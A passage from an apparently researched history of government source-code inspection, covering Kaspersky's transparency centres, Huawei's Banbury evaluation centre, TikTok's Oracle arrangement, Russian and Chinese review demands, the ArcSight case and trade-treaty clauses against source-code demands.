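Kaspersky, a Russian maker of antivirus software, has gone further than Microsoft in sharing its code. It opened its first review centre in Switzerland in 2018 and now lists 13, from Bogotá to Zurich. Business customers as well as government cybersecurity authorities can review the source code of every product that customers install on their own premises, and all versions of its builds and antivirus database updates. They can also rebuild the software to check that it matches what the company distributes.

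Few competitors offer anything similar. Kaspersky's *Protection beyond detection*, summarising a comparison of 14 security vendors, says that only three have centres for source-code review and that one of those admits only governments. Demand also seems modest, since a company article in CXO Insight ME counted just over 25 visits since 2018.

Kaspersky says it will never admit an intelligence or law enforcement agency with a mandate or capability for offensive cyber operations, whereas national defence agencies are among the typical participants in Microsoft's programme. Kaspersky's rule guards against reviewers exploiting the flaws they find, but it is hard to apply. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, for example, is part of GCHQ, the country's signals intelligence agency.

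In February 2023 Kaspersky still listed a centre in Woburn, Massachusetts. In June 2024 the US Commerce Department banned the company from selling antivirus and cybersecurity software in the United States. The ban applied to new contracts from 20 July and to software updates from 29 September.

The department gave its reasons in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Final Determination*. Kaspersky is subject to Russian law and did not dispute that it must comply with requests from the FSB, Russia's security service. Its software runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where it can reach everything on a computer. The software also receives regular updates, including new signatures, the patterns it uses to recognise malicious programs. Russia could use those updates to insert malicious code, or have the company withhold a signature from a particular customer.

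Kaspersky proposed changes to its American operations and staffing. The department answered that employees abroad, including in Russia, would still have technical access. It also considered several technical and operational measures and found none completely effective, partly because Kaspersky designs most of its software outside the United States, where an engineer could build in a vulnerability.

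The company also pointed to its safeguards against malicious code. The department replied that Kaspersky could do harm without inserting any, because it could tell Russian hackers which software a customer's computers run and where the weaknesses are. Inspecting source code does little to guard against this or against a withheld signature. A visitor to the centre in Madrid could examine every update Kaspersky has issued without learning whether a particular customer will get the next one.

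In its public determination, the department does not claim that anyone found a back door. It argues from what the Russian government could make Kaspersky do, and a clean inspection would not have answered that argument. The department's detailed reply to Kaspersky's proposals is confidential, so outsiders can't tell how it weighed source-code review.

A Chinese official could make a similar argument about Microsoft, which is subject to American law and regularly updates Windows. Reuters examined six Chinese government procurement guides published between December 2023 and May 2026 and reported that five did not recommend Microsoft (*Microsoft retreats in China but AI boom helps it keep a window*, The Standard). Chinese authorities had first gained access to Microsoft's source code about twenty years earlier. But Beijing also wants to favour domestic suppliers, so the guides are weak evidence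 of what its reviewers thought of the code.

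## Laboratories that test the code under government supervision: Huawei in Britain and TikTok in the United States

The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC), a laboratory in Banbury, Oxfordshire, opened in November 2010 under an agreement between the British government and Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment. British phone and broadband companies already used Huawei's products, and the government wanted to manage the risks of using them. A permanent team of 30 to 40 people tested Huawei's software there all year round, whereas visitors to Microsoft's inspection rooms get two weeks at most.

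### A laboratory that Huawei owned and GCHQ supervised

Huawei owned the centre and paid for it, but the state decided who could work there. All staff needed Developed Vetting, the clearance that Britain requires of members of its intelligence services. New recruits worked under escort until they passed, which typically took six months. Three people failed in 2017 and had to leave, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2018*. The vetting also made recruitment slow. According to the board's *Annual Report 2016*, the centre received 359 applications between April and December 2015. Nine people accepted offers, and one of them withdrew before starting.

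GCHQ and Huawei chose the centre's director together. For the 2015 appointment, Huawei drafted the job specification and GCHQ agreed to it. Ciaran Martin of GCHQ chaired the interview panel, which included Huawei's global cyber security officer. The panel picked David Pollington from Microsoft, and Huawei ratified the choice in Shenzhen.

An Oversight Board had supervised the centre since 2014. The head of GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) chaired it, and a Huawei executive was deputy chair. Other members came from government departments, BT and Vodafone. The board aimed for consensus, but GCHQ could decide if members disagreed. Huawei's executives still approved reports that badly damaged the company.

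Some rules protected the state against Huawei. The NCSC alone decided which products mattered to national security. Every year the government paid the accountants Ernst & Young to check whether Huawei's headquarters was interfering with the centre's work. They found no major problem, although Huawei often delivered equipment late. In 2020 it missed the deadline for six of nine hardware requests, according to the board's *Annual Report 2021*. The auditors did not judge the quality of the technical work or test who could get into the building.

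Other rules protected Huawei. The source code stayed in secure premises, and when the centre moved in 2018, both British security officials and Huawei's headquarters had to approve the new building. Board members could not copy information or pass it on without its owner's consent.

Since 2012 the centre had also reported each flaw to the NCSC, the affected operators and Huawei at the same time, which limited the intelligence service's chance to learn of a flaw first and exploit it. But if a flaw was of national significance, the centre could delay giving Huawei the full details to give British operators time to protect themselves. The board disclosed in its *Annual Report 2020* that the centre had done so in 2019. The delay meant that a laboratory Huawei owned had told a foreign intelligence service more about a serious flaw in Huawei's product than it had told Huawei.

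### Matching the code to the equipment

The centre could read Huawei's source code, but operators ran binaries that Huawei had built in China. To prove binary equivalence, a laboratory has to:

1. compile the source code it holds, with the same tools and settings as the vendor;
2. compare the result, byte by byte, with the binary installed in the network;
3. explain every difference.

Many differences are harmless. For example, a compiler may write the time of the build into the file, so two builds of the same code don't match. But a difference of one byte can matter. If the installed binary in the earlier login example contained 83 F8 63 instead of 83 F8 03, the account would lock after 99 failed attempts instead of three. The laboratory can accept two files that don't match if it can explain every difference.

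The centre first tried this in 2011 but failed because Huawei had not supplied all the source code. Staff at Huawei's headquarters had been extracting only the code for features that British operators had bought. Huawei redelivered the code by December 2017, and every new package contained more than the one it replaced. The centre's analysts had apparently been working on incomplete code for roughly seven years.

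Even with all the code, Huawei's engineers and the centre could repeatably build only one of the four pilot products they had attempted by mid-2018, a piece of broadband equipment. No British operator could install the version they built, because it depended on other software versions that were not in the operators' networks.

In its *Annual Report 2019*, the board explained why the work was going so badly. The virtual machines on which Huawei built its software contained leftovers from earlier builds. Many tools were well out of support, and some compilers could produce different output from the same source. Components with the same version number differed significantly. The centre could not easily recreate many of the build environments. The centre and the NCSC agreed that Huawei would do better to redesign its build process from scratch than to keep matching products one at a time.

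By the end of 2019 the centre had verified that eight builds matched their source code, but each match still required special work. Huawei promised that all official releases of the carrier products it sold in Britain from December 2020 would match their source code.

Engineers can avoid most of this trouble with reproducible builds, which yield exactly the same file from the same source, tools and settings. They fix the compiler version and the order in which it reads the source files, and replace the time of the build with a constant. An inspector then only has to compare short digital fingerprints of the two files. The maintainers of Debian, a version of Linux, have worked towards this for years so that outsiders can check its binaries against its published source.

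Even a perfect match can be trusted only if the compiler can. Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, showed why in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. He described a compiler that recognises the login program and compiles it to accept a secret password. An inspector could find that trick in the compiler's source, so Thompson added a second, which inserts both tricks whenever the compiler compiles a new copy of itself. The attacker can then delete both from the source, and anyone who uses the corrupted binary to rebuild the compiler from this clean source gets another corrupted compiler.

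A laboratory that takes its compiler from the vendor could therefore build a binary that matches the installed one and contains the same back door. David Wheeler developed one defence, which is to compile the compiler's source with an unrelated compiler, use the result to compile that source again, and compare the output with the vendor's compiler. This works if the build is reproducible and the same attacker has not corrupted both compilers. Applying it to Huawei's collection of old tools, some of them unpredictable, would have been a large project in itself.

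Binary equivalence establishes only that the code the analysts are reviewing is the code that runs on the equipment. As the board pointed out, it doesn't show that the code is good.

### What the analysts found

In 2016 the board told the National Security Adviser that the centre had given assurance that the risks were sufficiently mitigated. It repeated this in its 2017 report, when Huawei still had not redelivered all the missing code. In 2018 the board could provide "only limited assurance". One reason was the missing link between source code and binaries. Another was that Huawei relied on security-critical software from another supplier. Long-term support for that software would end in 2020, often before Huawei retired the products that contained it.

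| Year of testing | Product evaluations completed | Evaluations of operators' networks completed | Board's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 10 | 4 | Risks sufficiently mitigated |
| 2017 | 27 | 3 | Only limited assurance |
| 2018 | 39 | 3 | Limited assurance; no material progress |
| 2019 | 42 | 4 | Limited assurance; limited progress |
| 2020 | 24 | 5 | No overall improvement in quality |

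Skadden's *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei* (2019) called the 2019 government report the most detailed public statement of concern about Huawei's security that any government had made. Much of the government report's evidence came from two versions of the software for a 4G base station. The older version contained 70 full copies of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, spanning four OpenSSL versions, plus 304 partial copies. Huawei had cut the full copies to six in the newer version, but it still appeared to contain code vulnerable to ten publicly known OpenSSL flaws, some dating back to 2006.

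The centre also counted how often the program used unsafe functions, which copy data into memory without checking that it fits. An attacker who sends too much data to such a function may be able to take over the machine. On a circuit board that faced the public network, about 11 per cent of direct calls to one family of copying functions went to unsafe versions, as did 22 per cent of those to another family. Huawei's own rules prohibited the unsafe versions.

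Some of the code was also misleading. Programmers had defined a function called "SAFE_LIBRARY_memcpy" so that it discarded the size limit and ran the ordinary unsafe version. A reviewer would see the word "safe" on every line that called the function. The board thought some developers might be trying to hide bad practice instead of fixing it.

Huawei accepted the criticism and promised to spend $2 billion over five years on improving its engineering. The board regarded this as an initial budget for activities that Huawei had not yet specified.

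In 2019 the centre found critical flaws in Huawei's fixed-line broadband equipment, and operators had to take what the board called extraordinary action. In fixing the flaws, Huawei added a command that could switch off some of the product's defences. These may be the flaws whose details the centre withheld from Huawei, but the board did not say which flaw was nationally significant. To the NCSC's knowledge, nobody had exploited the flaws in Britain.

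Huawei did better at fixing specific problems in 2020, including every vulnerability the centre reported that year. Only a quarter of the circuit boards that depended on the outdated operating system still needed attention from Huawei and the operators. Yet new tests continued to reveal similar problems, and the oversight board saw "no overall improvement" towards the quality the NCSC expected.

### Did the centre work?

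The NCSC regarded the discovery of so many defects as "an indication of the model working properly". In 2018 alone the evaluation centre reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to British operators, who could then protect their networks. These operators probably knew more about their equipment than most telecoms buyers did. The NCSC also learned enough about the installed equipment to direct Huawei's repairs if necessary, which it did in one case in 2019.

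The argument against the centre is that Britain wanted assurance and had less of it after years of work. In 2010 the NCSC's predecessor had demanded proper management of source code and build tools. In 2016 the centre described many of the remaining defects, but Huawei rejected its findings, and the same defects were still there in 2018. Analysts could not make a company with well over 100,000 employees change how it wrote software, even when they told it what was wrong. Operators had already installed the equipment, and some repairs required new hardware.

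The centre was good at finding flaws, and its later reports were more useful than the earlier ones because they made clear how little assurance the centre could give. The reassurances given in 2016 and 2017 are harder to defend because nobody had shown that the code the centre examined was the code in the network.

The centre also could not settle whether China had planted a back door, which worried many politicians. The NCSC did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused the defects. But Crypto AG's secret owners had wanted their weaknesses to look like honest mistakes, and a deliberate flaw of that kind would be hard to recognise in code with hundreds of real mistakes.

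### Why Britain excluded Huawei from 5G

In January 2020 the British government still planned to let operators use Huawei equipment under restrictions, with the centre's work as one of the conditions. It abandoned this plan in July, after the United States tightened its sanctions in May to restrict Huawei's access to chips that foreign factories made with American technology. Huawei would have to redesign its products around other parts, and the NCSC feared that it and the centre could not provide enough assurance about some of them. The centre had begun analysing modified products in late 2019 and had already concluded that it would need to work much more on hardware.

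So the official reason was that future products would be too hard to check, not that the centre had found a back door. Diplomacy probably mattered too, because the US government had repeatedly called Huawei a national security threat.

In 2022 the UK government made its policy on Huawei legally binding. *Huawei legal notices issued* lists an immediate ban on installing new Huawei equipment in 5G networks and a deadline of the end of 2027 for removing existing equipment. Operators had to remove Huawei equipment from their core networks by the end of 2023, but could keep it in up to 35 per cent of the full-fibre access network.

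American sanctions also made it hard for the laboratory itself to get testing tools. As part of Huawei UK, it was on the US Entity List, which restricts exports to the organisations it names. In November 2020 Huawei moved the laboratory into a separate company, Cyber Security Evaluations Limited, which was not on the list but which Huawei still owned indirectly.

The Oversight Board has since closed. According to TelcoTitans' *UK government shutters Huawei oversight committee despite continued presence*, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology said that "stronger departmental governance arrangements" had replaced it. It is unclear whether the laboratory is still testing equipment. Huawei equipment remains in British networks, but the 2021 report appears to be the board's last, so the public has lost its best source on how well the arrangement works.

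### Oracle and TikTok

TikTok, the video app created by the Chinese company ByteDance, offered the United States a different arrangement, called Project Texas. Oracle, an American software and cloud company, would store American users' data, review TikTok's source code, compile the app and deliver it to the app stores. Because Oracle would compile the code it had reviewed, this would largely avoid the problem the Banbury laboratory had worked on for a decade, which was confirming that the binary matched the reviewed source. It would also be harder for TikTok to secretly change the code after the review, though Oracle would still have to understand each change before building it.

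American officials doubted that Oracle could keep up with reviewing TikTok's code. Congress passed a law in 2024 that would ban TikTok unless ByteDance sold it, and TikTok challenged the law in court. The Justice Department replied that the platform had about two billion lines of source code and that Oracle would need three years to review them. Much of the code would presumably have changed by then. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025.

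A year later, a joint venture took responsibility for the American app's data, algorithm and software security. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi investor MGX each own 15 per cent, and ByteDance has kept 19.9 per cent. Under the terms the venture announced in January 2026, Oracle's American cloud holds the recommendation algorithm, which chooses the videos each user sees, and Oracle continually helps to review and validate the source code. The venture retrains, tests and updates the algorithm using American users' data.

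The retraining goes beyond anything Huawei agreed to in Britain. A recommendation algorithm depends heavily on numbers learned from users' behaviour, much as an AI model depends on its weights. Training the system from scratch would discard the numbers ByteDance had produced, but adjusting ByteDance's version could preserve some of its old tendencies. The announced terms seem to allow either approach. The venture could not tell from the source code alone whether those tendencies had survived, so it also has to test what the system recommends.

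Oracle has a conflict of interest because it owns part of the business it checks and also hosts that business's data. A finding serious enough to shut TikTok down in America would cost Oracle money. Huawei's ownership of the Banbury laboratory created a similar conflict, which Britain tried to limit with outside auditors and a board on which GCHQ had the final say.

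## Source code as a condition of sale: Russia, China and the rules made in response

Russia and China have set conditions for whole classes of foreign products, whereas Britain designed the Banbury laboratory for Huawei alone and the United States negotiated separately over TikTok. Some vendors have had to show their source code before they could sell in Russia or China. A few have given up the market rather than accept the terms.

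### How Russian certification works

Two Russian agencies certify most security products. The Federal Security Service (FSB), the main successor to the KGB, covers encryption. The Federal Service for Technical and Export Control (FSTEC), a defence agency that counters cyber-espionage, covers products such as firewalls and antivirus programs. Without a certificate, a vendor cannot sell such products to much of the Russian state.

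The agencies leave much of the reading to accredited laboratories. The vendor hires a laboratory, which examines the code and reports its results, and the agency grants or refuses the certificate. In 1999, FSTEC's predecessor instructed laboratories to look for "undeclared capabilities", meaning functions that the documentation leaves out, and to check that the source code was complete and corresponded to the compiled program. Russia's written rules therefore called for binary equivalence about 12 years before the Banbury laboratory first tried to verify it. It is unclear how thoroughly Russian laboratories checked this for foreign products.

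Russia's requests multiplied after it annexed Crimea in 2014, according to Fortune's *More Tech Giants Are Bowing to Russian Demands for Security Secrets* (2017), a Reuters investigation. FSTEC's records listed source-code reviews of 13 Western products between 1996 and 2013, compared with 28 reviews in the three years before the article appeared. Cisco, IBM, SAP, McAfee and Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) had all let Russia review code. A company that refused could wait indefinitely for approval, in a market worth an estimated $18.4 billion in 2017.

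The companies said reviewers worked in "clean rooms", secure facilities where they could not copy or alter the code. SAP used a facility in Germany, and McAfee used its own premises in the United States. Cisco said it sometimes let regulators inspect small parts of its code in independent laboratories that it trusted, after checking those parts for vulnerabilities.

The rooms resemble Microsoft's, but the reviewers come from companies, several of which have had links to the Russian military. Echelon, a Moscow laboratory accredited by the FSB, calls itself private and independent, but its website displayed Defence Ministry medals for protecting state secrets and sometimes listed its chief executive, Alexey Markov, as head of a ministry attestation centre. Markov told Reuters that the medals were insignificant and that the title only meant he was a certified outside tester. The laboratory that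 reviewed IBM's code began under the auspices of a Defence Ministry institute. The vendor pays these laboratories, but they need state accreditation to do this work, so they have good reason to satisfy the state.

American officials told Reuters that they had warned companies about the reviews. They said they had no power to stop one unless the technology had restricted military uses or the review violated sanctions.

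In December 2016 President Obama sanctioned the FSB over Russian interference in the US election, which briefly barred American companies from dealing with the agency that approved their products. Fortune's *Tech Giants Have Been Lobbying to Soften a Ban* (2017) reported that they quietly lobbied Washington to soften the ban. In February 2017 the US Treasury let the companies apply for FSB import permits again, as long as they paid the agency no more than $5,000 a year in fees.

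### ArcSight

The best-known Russian review concerned ArcSight, security monitoring software that HPE sold for computer networks. It collects activity records from servers, firewalls and individual computers, and alerts analysts to suspicious patterns, such as a burst of failed logins. The US Army, Navy and Air Force all used it, and it helped protect SIPRNet, a Pentagon network for classified information.

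HPE wanted to sell ArcSight to Russia's public sector too, and in 2016 Echelon reviewed the source code for FSTEC. Reuters revealed the review in an article that Fortune ran as *HP Enterprise Let Russia Scrutinize Cyberdefense System Used by Pentagon* (2017). HPE said the review took place under close supervision at one of its research centres outside Russia, and that no code left the premises. The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in *HP Shared ArcSight Source Code with Russians* that HPE gave the Russians a copy, a stronger claim than the Reuters report made.

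HPE had not told the Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs the Pentagon's networks, about the review. Military contracts didn't specifically require vendors to disclose such reviews. The agency had not asked to review ArcSight's code before buying the product, and it generally didn't ask to review the code of off-the-shelf software. Echelon may therefore have known ArcSight's code better than the American military did. The Pentagon's logistics agency wrote in April 2017 that it could not consider competitors to ArcSight without overhauling its existing infrastructure.

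HPE said the review had found no "backdoor vulnerabilities" and would not elaborate. That wording does not rule out ordinary vulnerabilities, which are much more common. In a 2014 paper, Echelon's directors reported finding vulnerabilities in half of the Russian and foreign software they had reviewed.

Markov said he had to report any vulnerability to the Russian government, but did so only after telling the developer and getting its permission. FSTEC said that laboratories inform the developer immediately and then submit a report to a government database. If both accounts are accurate, the developer learns of a vulnerability before the government does. But the developer may need months to write a fix and get customers to install it, and neither Markov nor FSTEC mentioned waiting for that.

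Rosenzweig (2017), in *Source Code Review for Thee... But Not For Me*, conceded that Russia's stated purpose, checking that American intelligence had not planted spy tools, sounded reasonable. The Crypto AG revelations of 2020 make it sound more reasonable. But an honest search for back doors would look almost the same to a supervising HPE employee as a search for ways into the Pentagon's systems.

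### The companies that refused

Symantec, an American maker of security software, accepted Russian reviews until 2016, when it stopped using outside testers that had ties to a foreign state or earned most of their revenue from government-mandated tests. It told Reuters that Echelon "didn't meet our bar" for independence. Symantec did not believe Russia had tried to hack its products, but it would not accept the risk to their integrity. It could no longer get approval for some of its business products in Russia and described its remaining business there as minimal.

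A later Reuters report, carried by Fortune (2017), described a broader Symantec policy of refusing any source-code review that a government required for market entry. A more independent laboratory would therefore not have changed the company's decision. McAfee adopted a similar policy in 2017. Micro Focus, the British company that had just bought ArcSight, said that October that it would restrict reviews by "high-risk" governments.

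Both refusals came from companies whose main business was security. Customers who doubt their antivirus program have little reason to keep it, whereas SAP's customers buy accounting and logistics software and may worry less about who has read the source code.

The companies that agreed to source code reviews did not keep their access to the Russian market for long, and they could not take back what the reviewers had learned. Most large Western vendors stopped selling in Russia after it invaded Ukraine in 2022. President Putin then ordered state bodies to stop using foreign software in critical infrastructure by 2025.

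### Section 1655

In October 2017 Jeanne Shaheen (2017), a Democratic senator from New Hampshire, wrote to the defence secretary, James Mattis, expressing "deep concerns" about the ArcSight review. Congress responded the following August with section 1655 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2019. The section forbids the Pentagon to use certain products unless the supplier discloses such reviews, but it does not forbid companies to show their code to Russia.

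The department's proposed rule, in the Federal Register (2024), summarises three disclosures:

- For software developed specially for the department, the supplier must say whether it has let a foreign government review the code, or has an obligation to allow it.
- For any product that the department uses or intends to use, it must say the same about governments on a special list. Another section of the act, 1654, requires the list, which covers countries that pose a cybersecurity risk.
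- It must say whether it holds or has sought an export licence for information technology that contains code written specially for the department.

The first two disclosures cover the period since August 2013, five years before the act became law, so they would have included the ArcSight review. If the defence secretary finds that a disclosure reveals a risk to national security, he must take the measures he considers appropriate to reduce it. He can also write enforceable conditions into the contract. A supplier that discloses everything could therefore keep its business, depending on what it has disclosed.

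The department took more than six years to propose a rule that would put these duties into its contracts. The draft of November 2024 covers information technology, cybersecurity, industrial control systems and weapons. It applies to ordinary commercial products, very small purchases and subcontractors, but exempts open-source software. Companies would have to keep their disclosures up to date for the life of the contract. According to Inside Government Contracts' *Department of Defense Publishes Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2024), the draft does not distinguish between American and foreign companies.

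The draft seems to go further than the act on commercial products. According to the department's summary, past reviews of such a product matter only if a listed government carried them out. But the draft contract clause asks about reviews by any "foreign person or foreign government", so Microsoft would have to report that British and Australian officials have read Windows. Read literally, the clause might even cover a company's own foreign engineers. The software trade body SIIA and other associations made a similar complaint in *Multi-association comments regarding DFARS Case 2018–D064 Disclosure of Information Regarding Foreign Obligations* (2025). In its summary, SIIA warned that the burden could reduce the number of companies willing to work for the department.

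The department expects about 12,400 companies a year to file disclosures, and estimates that each filing will take half an hour. That seems too short for a large vendor that has to find out who has seen its code since 2013.

The department appears not to have issued a final rule, eight years after Congress acted. A separate rule it proposed in May 2026 concerns foreign ownership of contractors and foreign influence over them (Federal Register, 2026). Until the department finishes the source-code rule, its contracts will lack the standard clause that would have required disclosure from HPE.

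### China's demands

China first got access to foreign source code by accepting an offer from Microsoft. CNITSEC, the state centre that tests the security of information technology for the Chinese government, joined Microsoft's Government Security Program on 28 February 2003, about six weeks after its launch. Recorded Future, an American security firm, concluded in 2017 that the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service, ran CNITSEC.

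A 2009 US diplomatic cable, later released by WikiLeaks, claimed that CNITSEC had shared its access with selected Chinese security companies, including Topsec, which had employed Lin Yong, the founder of a well-known nationalist hacker group. According to the cable, Lin left Topsec in March 2003, so he can hardly have had time to learn much from the code. But if the cable was right about the companies, Microsoft's source code was available to organizations other than the agency that signed the agreement.

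In 2014 Chinese regulators moved to make source code disclosure compulsory for some products. They told banks that three-quarters of their information technology should be "secure and controllable" by 2019. Guidelines issued that December defined the term for each type of product, and for some types they required vendors to file source code with the banking regulator. The New York Times reported in January 2015 that vendors would also have to submit to intrusive audits and build in back doors. American business groups protested, and in April the regulators suspended the guidelines.

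IBM made a more limited concession. The Wall Street Journal reported in October 2015 that the company had begun to let Chinese officials examine some of its source code in a controlled room, but they could not take any of it away.

China's later laws rely on security reviews and mention source code much less. Under the Cybersecurity Law, which took effect in June 2017, operators of critical infrastructure must submit a purchase for review if it might affect national security. Under the detailed rules, which the government revised in 2020 and 2022, the buyer must require its supplier to cooperate with the reviewers. The rules don't list source code among the documents to submit, but they let the reviewers ask for more material, and a vendor under review can't easily refuse.

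A vendor may fail a security review without learning why. In May 2023 the Chinese internet regulator announced that products from Micron, an American maker of memory chips, had failed a review because of "relatively serious" security problems, and told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying them. It did not say publicly what the problems were. The United States had been restricting China's access to advanced chips for months, and many observers saw the decision as retaliation.

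In 2016, when a Chinese standards committee was drafting tests for "secure and controllable" products, Microsoft told it that sharing source code does not prove that a product is secure, only that source code exists. Britain's long struggle to match Huawei's code to its equipment supports this objection. But Microsoft was inconsistent, because that same year it had promoted its own source-code inspection rooms as a way to rule out back doors.

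### Windows 10 China Government Edition

Microsoft also tried to reassure China by giving it control over how Windows runs. China had barred Windows 8 from new government computers in May 2014. In December 2015 Microsoft announced a joint venture with China Electronics Technology Group (CETC), a state-owned defence electronics company, to adapt Windows 10 for the Chinese government. CETC took 51 per cent of the venture and Microsoft 49 per cent, but Microsoft kept ownership of the core Windows technology.

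The result, which Microsoft presented in Shanghai in May 2017, was Windows 10 China Government Edition. It differed from the ordinary business edition in three main ways:

1. Microsoft removed features that Chinese officials did not need, such as OneDrive, its online file storage.
2. The government could control updates and telemetry, the data about its own operation that Windows normally sends to Microsoft.
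3. The government could use its own encryption algorithms.

Chinese customs and the city of Shanghai were among the first to test it, and Lenovo agreed to install it on new computers.

Each change addressed a particular suspicion. Removing the online storage service meant that documents couldn't leak through it, and using a Chinese encryption algorithm removed any worry that the NSA had weakened an American one. Control over updates matters most. It let officials hold an update back and test it first, which partly addressed the kind of worry that later led to the American ban on Kaspersky. But delaying updates is risky, because attackers study each published fix to find the flaw it repairs and then attack computers that haven't installed it.

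The Chinese edition of Windows still left China dependent on Microsoft's code. A flaw that Microsoft had hidden or missed in the core of Windows would be in that edition too. To find it, officials would have had to read the source code under the separate Government Security Program, then confirm that their edition was built from that code.

In the end China mostly chose to replace Windows. In December 2023 CNITSEC, the centre that had signed Microsoft's agreement 20 years earlier, published a list of "safe and reliable" processors and operating systems for government buyers, all from Chinese companies. The Financial Times reported in March 2024 that applicants had to submit their complete development documents and code, but that the most important criterion was how much of the design, development and production took place in China. Microsoft could in principle have submitted its documents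 and code, but it could not have met the requirement for work done in China.

Neither partner appears to have published a figure for how many government computers ever ran the China edition or still do. Microsoft can't have lost much of its income over this. Its president, Brad Smith, told a congressional committee in June 2024 that China brought in about 1.5 per cent of the company's revenue.

### Trade treaties

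Governments whose companies faced such demands have tried to outlaw them by treaty. The best-known clauses are in the USMCA, the trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, and the CPTPP, a Pacific trade agreement whose members include Japan, Canada, Australia and, since 2024, Britain. Both prohibit members from demanding access to the source code of another member's company as a condition for importing, selling or using that company's software, though their exceptions differ.

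| | CPTPP, Article 14.17 | USMCA, Article 19.16 |
|---|---|---|
| What it protects | Source code of mass-market software | Source code of any software, and algorithms expressed in that code |
| Software for critical infrastructure | Not protected | No special exception |
| Regulators and courts | May require changes that make software comply with the law; court orders in patent disputes still apply | May demand the code for a specific investigation, inspection, enforcement action or court case, with safeguards against disclosure |
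| Government purchases | Outside the chapter | Outside the chapter |

The exceptions cover much of the source code access described in this history. Under either treaty, a government can inspect software before buying it for its own offices. Under the CPTPP it can also demand the code of software for power grids or telephone networks, so its clause would probably not have prevented something like the Banbury laboratory. The two clauses would mainly prevent a government from requiring source code for every phone or accounting program on sale to the public.

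Neither Russia nor China has joined either agreement, although China applied to join the CPTPP in 2021. The clauses therefore bind countries that had mostly not been demanding source code.

In 2019 the United States proposed a similar rule for the electronic commerce agreement that many members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) were negotiating. In October 2023 it withdrew its support for that proposal and for proposals on the free flow of data across borders. The office of the US Trade Representative said it wanted to leave Congress room to regulate technology companies. Opponents of the source-code clause feared that companies would use it to keep regulators from examining automated decisions in areas such as hiring and credit. Industry groups and some senators said the withdrawal would help China. The text that negotiators published in July 2024 has no source-code clause.

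The opponents' objection was reasonable, since a regulator may not know that it needs a "specific investigation" until it has looked at the code. The European Union has given its regulators powers to examine AI models. But a treaty can distinguish between a regulator with a legal reason to see code and a ministry that demands it from every company entering the market, as the USMCA roughly does. Neither treaty mentions model weights. Weights are not human-readable text, so a demand for them might well fall outside a ban on demanding "source code".

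### The Indian proposal

India's reported plan for smartphones resembles the demands the CPTPP clause forbids, since phones are mass-market products and the plan would apply to all of them. But India belongs to neither agreement, so phone makers could not rely on those clauses against it.

Makers would also have to alert the government to major software updates under the plan, according to The Star. The alerts would help a laboratory keep its findings current, and would tell officials when each update was coming. If the alerts turned into requests for approval, they could delay urgent repairs to serious flaws.

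Besides denying that it was seeking source code, the IT ministry said consultations were continuing and promised to consider industry's legitimate concerns "with an open mind", Business Recorder reported. The Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, also objected. It rejected any system that gave the state access to confidential source code and accused the government of trying to micromanage how people use their own phones. It was concerned about the owners' freedom and privacy, which even a perfectly secure laboratory would not protect.

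### Have reviews helped attackers?

Six former American intelligence officials told Reuters that the ArcSight review could help Moscow find weaknesses in the software and keep the US military from detecting an attack. Allen Pomeroy, who used to help customers build their ArcSight systems, said that responding to such an attack would be "frankly impossible". Schneier pointed out that any weakness would endanger every ArcSight customer, not only the Pentagon.

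A clean room does little about this danger. Its rules against copying protect the vendor's investment in the code much better than they protect the vendor's customers, because a reviewer can remember a flaw without copying any code. To take an invented example, suppose a reviewer notices that ArcSight stops recording events from any computer whose name is longer than 255 characters. An attacker who knew this could give a hijacked computer a very long name and work unobserved.

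The vendors have some good replies. A skilled attacker can find flaws in a binary without the source code, though usually more slowly. Cisco searches its code for flaws before anyone else sees it. Markov argued that everyone benefits when a laboratory finds a flaw, because the developer can fix it. Alan Paller, founder of the SANS Institute, which trains security analysts, noted that an attacker would have to get past firewalls and other defences before exploiting a flaw in ArcSight on a military network. But ArcSight was meant to warn the military about attackers who had already got past those defences, which weakens his point.

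No one appears to have publicly traced an attack to a Russian or Chinese source-code review. None of the officials Reuters interviewed in June 2017 could name one, and nobody it spoke to about ArcSight that October knew of one.

This is weaker evidence than it seems, because an attack looks the same whether the attacker found the flaw by reading source code in a clean room or by testing the product elsewhere. Investigators would probably need a defector or the reviewers' own notes to tell the difference.

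The 2009 cable came close to linking source-code access to the Blaster worm, which infected Windows computers around the world in August 2003. It mentioned the worm and said that Venustech, another Chinese company with access to Microsoft's code through CNITSEC, had ties to the hacker group XFocus. XFocus had published code to exploit the flaw that Blaster used. But Polish researchers had found that flaw, and XFocus published its code only after Microsoft had released a fix, which anyone could study, so XFocus could have written the exploit without access to the source code.

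There is better evidence about a different channel, mandatory vulnerability reporting. Since September 2021 China has required companies that sell network products there to report any vulnerability to the government within 48 hours of learning about it, which is often before a fix exists. In its *Digital Defense Report* for 2022, Microsoft said that Chinese state hackers were using more previously unknown flaws and that the new reporting rules were a likely reason. Microsoft inferred this link and did not trace an attack, but the inference is plausible because a vulnerability report gives an intelligence service the flaw itself, whereas a reviewer in a clean room has to find one in millions of lines of code. The suspected leak of Microsoft's vulnerability alerts in 2025 also involved descriptions of flaws. A vendor deciding whether to accept a review should therefore consider who receives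 the laboratory's report, and how soon, at least as carefully as the security of the review room.

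## Source-code review in patent and copyright lawsuits

Symantec could turn away Russia's reviewers and give up the sales, but a company facing an American lawsuit over its software has no such choice. Before trial, each side must give the other relevant evidence, a process called discovery, and in a patent or copyright case this often includes source code. Because the other side may be a direct competitor, judges issue protective orders, which limit who may see the material and what they may do with it.

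The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, which covers Silicon Valley, publishes a template called the *Stipulated Protective Order for Litigation Involving Patents*. A guide for judges from WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, uses the court's default order to illustrate how courts balance disclosure against secrecy. The order has three tiers: confidential material, material for "attorneys' eyes only", and source code. The source-code rules are optional, and the two sides can negotiate changes before the judge signs.

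### What the model order requires

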